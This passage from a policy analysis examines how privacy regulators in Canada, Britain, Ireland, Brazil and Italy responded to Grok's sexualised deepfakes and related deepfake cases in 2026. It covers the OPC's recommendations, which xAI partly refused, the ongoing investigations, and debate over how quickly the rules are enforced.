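No American body signed the Statement, so any signatory that acts against X Corp. or xAI does so from abroad, and may struggle to collect a fine if the company has no assets in the signatory's country.

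American states have partly filled this gap with other laws. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February, for offering a tool that let users make sexualised images of women and children. The states are suing under consumer protection law and want compensation, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026). SpaceX replied that the users who made such images had broken its terms of service. Consumer law suits this case less well than privacy law would, because many of the women in the images were never Grok's customers.

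In July, xAI sued Minnesota over a state law aimed at AI-generated nudes (Magalhães, 2026, *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*).

### What Canada asked for, and what it got

In its findings of 11 June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) made five recommendations to X Corp. and xAI:

1. Suspend Grok Imagine immediately on all their products, until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes.
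2. Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating and reducing other privacy risks from image generators and new products.
3. Give the OPC an independent audit of the safeguards on all three versions of Grok every year, with statistics on how well they work, until the problem is fully resolved.
4. Within six months, document that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and don't wait for a scandal before doing so.
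5. Within three months, report progress on plans that xAI was already exploring, such as prominent warnings for users, more audits and better checks before release.

The companies refused the first recommendation and accepted the other four. They said they already had the processes described in the second and would report in six months on how they were refining them.

They also disagreed with the OPC's conclusions. They said that NCII and sexual images of children had no place on their services, and that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images and acted immediately when they learned of any. With the new safeguards in place, they did not think a suspension was warranted.

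Their actions give this position some support. X Corp. had suspended users who broke its rules repeatedly or egregiously, and had reported some of them to the police. It had retrained its safety staff and tightened its internal guidelines twice in January. xAI had begun searching social media sites for pictures that might break its rules. In July, xAI sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of minors. *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar ‘deepfakes’ sexuais* (Souza, 2026) described this as a pioneering case of an AI company suing a user for misuse. The lawsuit also fits the companies' argument that users bear the main responsibility.

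A full suspension would also have been drastic, because it would have taken the tool away from everyone who used it lawfully, and the recommendation's wording does not limit it to Canada. The OPC could instead have asked the companies to suspend only the editing of photographs that show people. That would have stopped most of the abuse while leaving users free to make landscapes and cartoons.

The companies refused a suspension on the grounds that their safeguards made it unnecessary, but they had not yet given the OPC evidence that those safeguards worked.

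The OPC therefore classed the complaint as "well-founded and not resolved", meaning that it found a breach of the law that the companies had not yet fixed to its satisfaction. The OPC has a milder category, "conditionally resolved", for companies that have committed to carrying out its recommendations.

The companies also promised to report every quarter, with statistics and supporting evidence, on what they have done to improve the safeguards, how well they remove harmful content and handle complaints, and how far they have got with the other recommendations. The reports are to continue until the problem of sexualised deepfakes is fully resolved.

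The three-month deadline passed in September 2026, and the six-month deadline falls on about 11 December. The companies committed to sending the reports to the OPC, but their commitments don't require anyone to publish them. Publishing at least the main figures would let the people depicted and other regulators see whether Grok has improved. If the companies break their promises, the commissioner's only legal recourse is to go to the Federal Court.

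### Cases in other countries

The table includes two more authorities: Italy's, known as the Garante, and Brazil's, the ANPD. Some of the Italian action came before the Statement.

| Authority | Who or what the case concerns | Main dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (OPC) | X Corp. and xAI, over Grok | Opened 15 January 2026, findings 11 June | Well-founded and not resolved |
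| UK (ICO) | X's Irish company and xAI, over Grok | Opened 3 February 2026 | No decision announced |
| Ireland (DPC) | X's Irish company, over Grok | Announced 17 February 2026 | No decision announced |
| Brazil (ANPD) | X, over Grok | Recommendation 20 January 2026, order in February | No final decision announced |
| Italy (Garante) | The nudification service ClothOff | Urgent order 1 October 2025 | Restriction on handling Italian users' data |
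| Italy (Garante) | People who use Grok, ChatGPT, ClothOff and similar tools | Adopted 18 December 2025 | Warning only |
| Italy (Garante) | The broadcaster R.T.I., over satirical deepfakes | Decision 23 July 2026 | Ban and reprimand, no fine |

**United Kingdom.** The ICO is examining whether X's Irish company and xAI used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, including their legal grounds for using it, and whether their technical design choices built suitable safeguards into Grok. If the ICO finds enough evidence of a breach, it must consider the companies' reply before making a final decision. When it opened the case, it said it would not comment further during the investigation.

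**Ireland.** The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) leads for the whole EU because X has its European base in Dublin. Its inquiry covers the GDPR's basic principles, the legal ground for the pictures, data protection by design and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. Because the case is cross-border, the DPC must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned before adopting it, and the EDPB settles any dispute they can't resolve.

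The Irish inquiry is narrower than the British one. It concerns pictures that people made and published within X and names only X's Irish company, so it does not appear to cover Grok's separate app. If xAI has no establishment of its own in the EU, the DPC has no special role in supervising it, and any national authority could act against it directly.

**Brazil.** On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer agency jointly recommended that X stop Grok from generating sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. According to Moraes, in *The Grok case in Brazil*, they also recommended that X create procedures within 30 days for finding and removing such images, give people an accessible way to complain, write an impact assessment specifically for Grok's generated content and suspend the accounts involved. These measures overlap with much of the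 Statement, published a month later, but are more detailed.

X told the Brazilian authorities that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. The authorities checked and found that Grok would still make sexualised deepfakes, according to TRT World. In February they ordered X to prevent this immediately and gave it five days to comply or risk fines and legal action. Digital Policy Alert's *National data protection authority federal public prosecutors office and national consumer secretariat* records that the prosecutors also demanded monthly reports on the number of removals and suspensions.

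Brazil's reporting duties resemble Canada's, but the authorities there could impose them without the company's agreement. They had also tested Grok themselves, so they did not have to rely on X's account of its safeguards.

The ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision in its Grok deepfakes probe by the end of June, according to MLex's *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, but no outcome had become public by early December. The ANPD is willing to fine large platforms. In August it fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failing to protect children's data (ANPD, 2026). In late November the ANPD was working with the justice ministry and the federal police to check platforms' safeguards against AI-generated sexual images of children, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

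**Italy and nudification.** The Garante issued an urgent order against ClothOff almost five months before the Statement. The order declared the service's processing of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted it for users in Italy (Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The company behind ClothOff is based in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian order is hard to enforce. The order doesn't seem to have deterred the wider trade either, since most of the largest nudification sites were still reachable from Italy more than a year later.

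The Garante adopted its warning on deepfakes on 18 December 2025, according to the official text in Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026). That was several days before xAI added the "Edit Image" button, though the warning is often associated with the Grok scandal. The Garante warned users of such tools that making and sharing deepfakes without the depicted person's consent can seriously breach data protection law. It also reminded the companies behind the tools to design them with privacy in mind.

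The Garante announced the warning on 8 January, when the pictures on X were already a scandal. It said it was working with the Irish regulator and reserved the right to take further steps, according to Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026). A warning under the GDPR concerns processing that is likely to break the law, so it does not establish that X or xAI broke it.

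### The newsreader who never said it

The Garante's decision against R.T.I., a Mediaset group company, is important because it does not concern sexual images. R.T.I.'s satirical programme *Striscia la Notizia* used AI to alter real footage of Enrico Mentana, who runs the news on the rival channel La7, so that he appeared to perform a script by the programme's writers. The clips showed him in his own studio with the La7 logo. Mentana complained that many viewers had believed the clips, and pointed to insults posted under them.

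PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) reports R.T.I.'s defence that it had paid La7 for the footage, had a right to satire, and had told viewers that the voice was artificial. R.T.I. also argued that the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes did not yet apply. Mentana replied that La7 could license clips of him but could not authorise anyone to alter them to his detriment.

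The Garante accepted that the clips were an exercise of free expression and that satire does not need the target's consent. But it found that viewers could not easily notice the alteration, and that the invented remarks were about real news events and not exaggerated enough to be an obvious joke. It also found the disclaimers too weak for an inattentive viewer or someone who switched on halfway through. The Garante therefore found that R.T.I. had breached the principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and the duty of data protection by design.

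The regulator banned R.T.I. from using Mentana's data in this way again and issued a formal reprimand. It imposed no fine because the legal question was new. R.T.I. had 30 days to explain how it would comply, and could appeal to the courts.

The decision shows that a privacy regulator can act against a misleading picture that isn't intimate and that no court has found defamatory. That supports the Statement's claim that existing law covers "other harmful content". The inattentive-viewer standard is demanding, though, and could discourage satirists who can't control how others cut and repost their clips. The ban covers only what R.T.I. did, so an obviously absurd parody, or one with a clear notice on screen throughout, might still be lawful.

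### Have the regulators acted together?

No signatories had announced a joint investigation of generated imagery by early December 2026. Regulators in Canada, Britain and Ireland each opened their own case before the Statement came out, and they are asking overlapping questions about the same product. The companies may therefore have to explain the same safeguards three times, and the regulators could reach different conclusions.

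Regulators also appear to have cooperated less formally. The ICO said it was working closely with international regulators on Grok, and the Italian authority said it was doing the same with Ireland's regulator. Neither disclosed what it had shared. The OPC's findings cite the companies' written answers and public sources as evidence, but nothing from a foreign regulator. The regulators may still have shared information, since such exchanges are often confidential, but outsiders can't tell whether the promise in the Statement has made a difference.

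Regulators can investigate companies jointly, as the British and Canadian regulators did with the genetic-testing company 23andMe, publishing their results in June 2025. The British regulator, the ICO, fined the company £2.31 million. The Canadian regulator had helped establish the same facts but had no power to fine. Differences in national powers are therefore no reason to avoid a joint case, and a regulator that cannot issue fines arguably has the most to gain from working with one that can.

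The Canadian findings may be the most useful information any signatory has shared. They describe what xAI's risk assessment left out, and Ireland's DPC is examining whether X's Irish company met its duty to carry out such an assessment. The findings give the DPC a better idea of what to ask for, though it still has to gather its own evidence and apply a different law.

Privacy regulators also have to coordinate with authorities that enforce other laws. In Britain, Ofcom is investigating whether X protected people from illegal content, while the ICO is investigating how X and xAI handled personal data. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* (2026), so of the two, only the ICO is investigating xAI, which developed Grok.

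Ofcom's case was also still open in December. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine X and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the service. The European Commission is running a similar case under the Digital Services Act.

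### Is privacy enforcement too slow?

The surge on X had largely subsided by the time Canada opened the first of the three main investigations. The Amsterdam court then banned the use of Grok to undress people in the Netherlands on 26 March 2026. Of the privacy authorities investigating Grok, only Brazil's had issued a binding order by that date.

Ireland attracts the most criticism because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The main reason is that a court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay it, and an appeal can delay this for years.

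The gap weakens the deterrent, though it doesn't show that the DPC is lenient. A company that launches a risky image generator in 2026 may not pay a fine for it until the product is obsolete, and a court could reduce or cancel the fine before then.

Courts can also overturn regulators' decisions or require them to be reconsidered. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over its data transfers and ordered it to stop them, but a court ruling later made the DPC reconsider the ban (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)). In March 2026 a court in Rome upheld an appeal against the Garante's 2024 decision on OpenAI, which had included a €15 million fine. The Garante has since removed the decision from its website, according to a notice on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). These cases are a good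 argument for careful investigations, because a quick decision does little for the people in the pictures if a court overturns it.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), who has studied how X assesses risks under the Act, questions whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it could have vigorously enforced its existing rules. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the network. Vergnolle writes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US government to enforce the Act less, and fears that a weak result on Grok would make harder cases, such as disinformation, almost hopeless. The criticism concerns platform law, but a privacy regulator that takes years over a case as clear as Grok raises the same doubts about enforcement.

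The regulators can reply that they often change what companies do long before they issue a fine. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had stopped training AI models on information its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). The DPC announced on 4 December that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). In Britain, ten AI developers changed their data practices after the ICO intervened (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

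None of these cases concerned generated images, but something similar may have happened with Grok. The ICO had contacted X and xAI by 7 January, and Ofcom had given X until 9 January to explain itself. xAI introduced its first technical restrictions on 8 January. The timing suggests that the regulators' questions helped prompt the restrictions, but it is impossible to say how much, because the companies were also facing intense publicity.

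Informal pressure works best when a company can easily give up what the regulator objects to. A company that drops a plan to train on private messages loses some data, but xAI would have lost one of its main products by suspending Grok Imagine. It refused when the Canadian commissioner, who had no power to order the suspension, asked for one. The GDPR allows faster action than a full investigation. In urgent cases, a national authority can impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months, even when another authority leads. Such a measure could have restricted the editing of photographs of real people in early January 2026 while the DPC investigated, and would have protected more people than a fine that X might pay in the 2030s.
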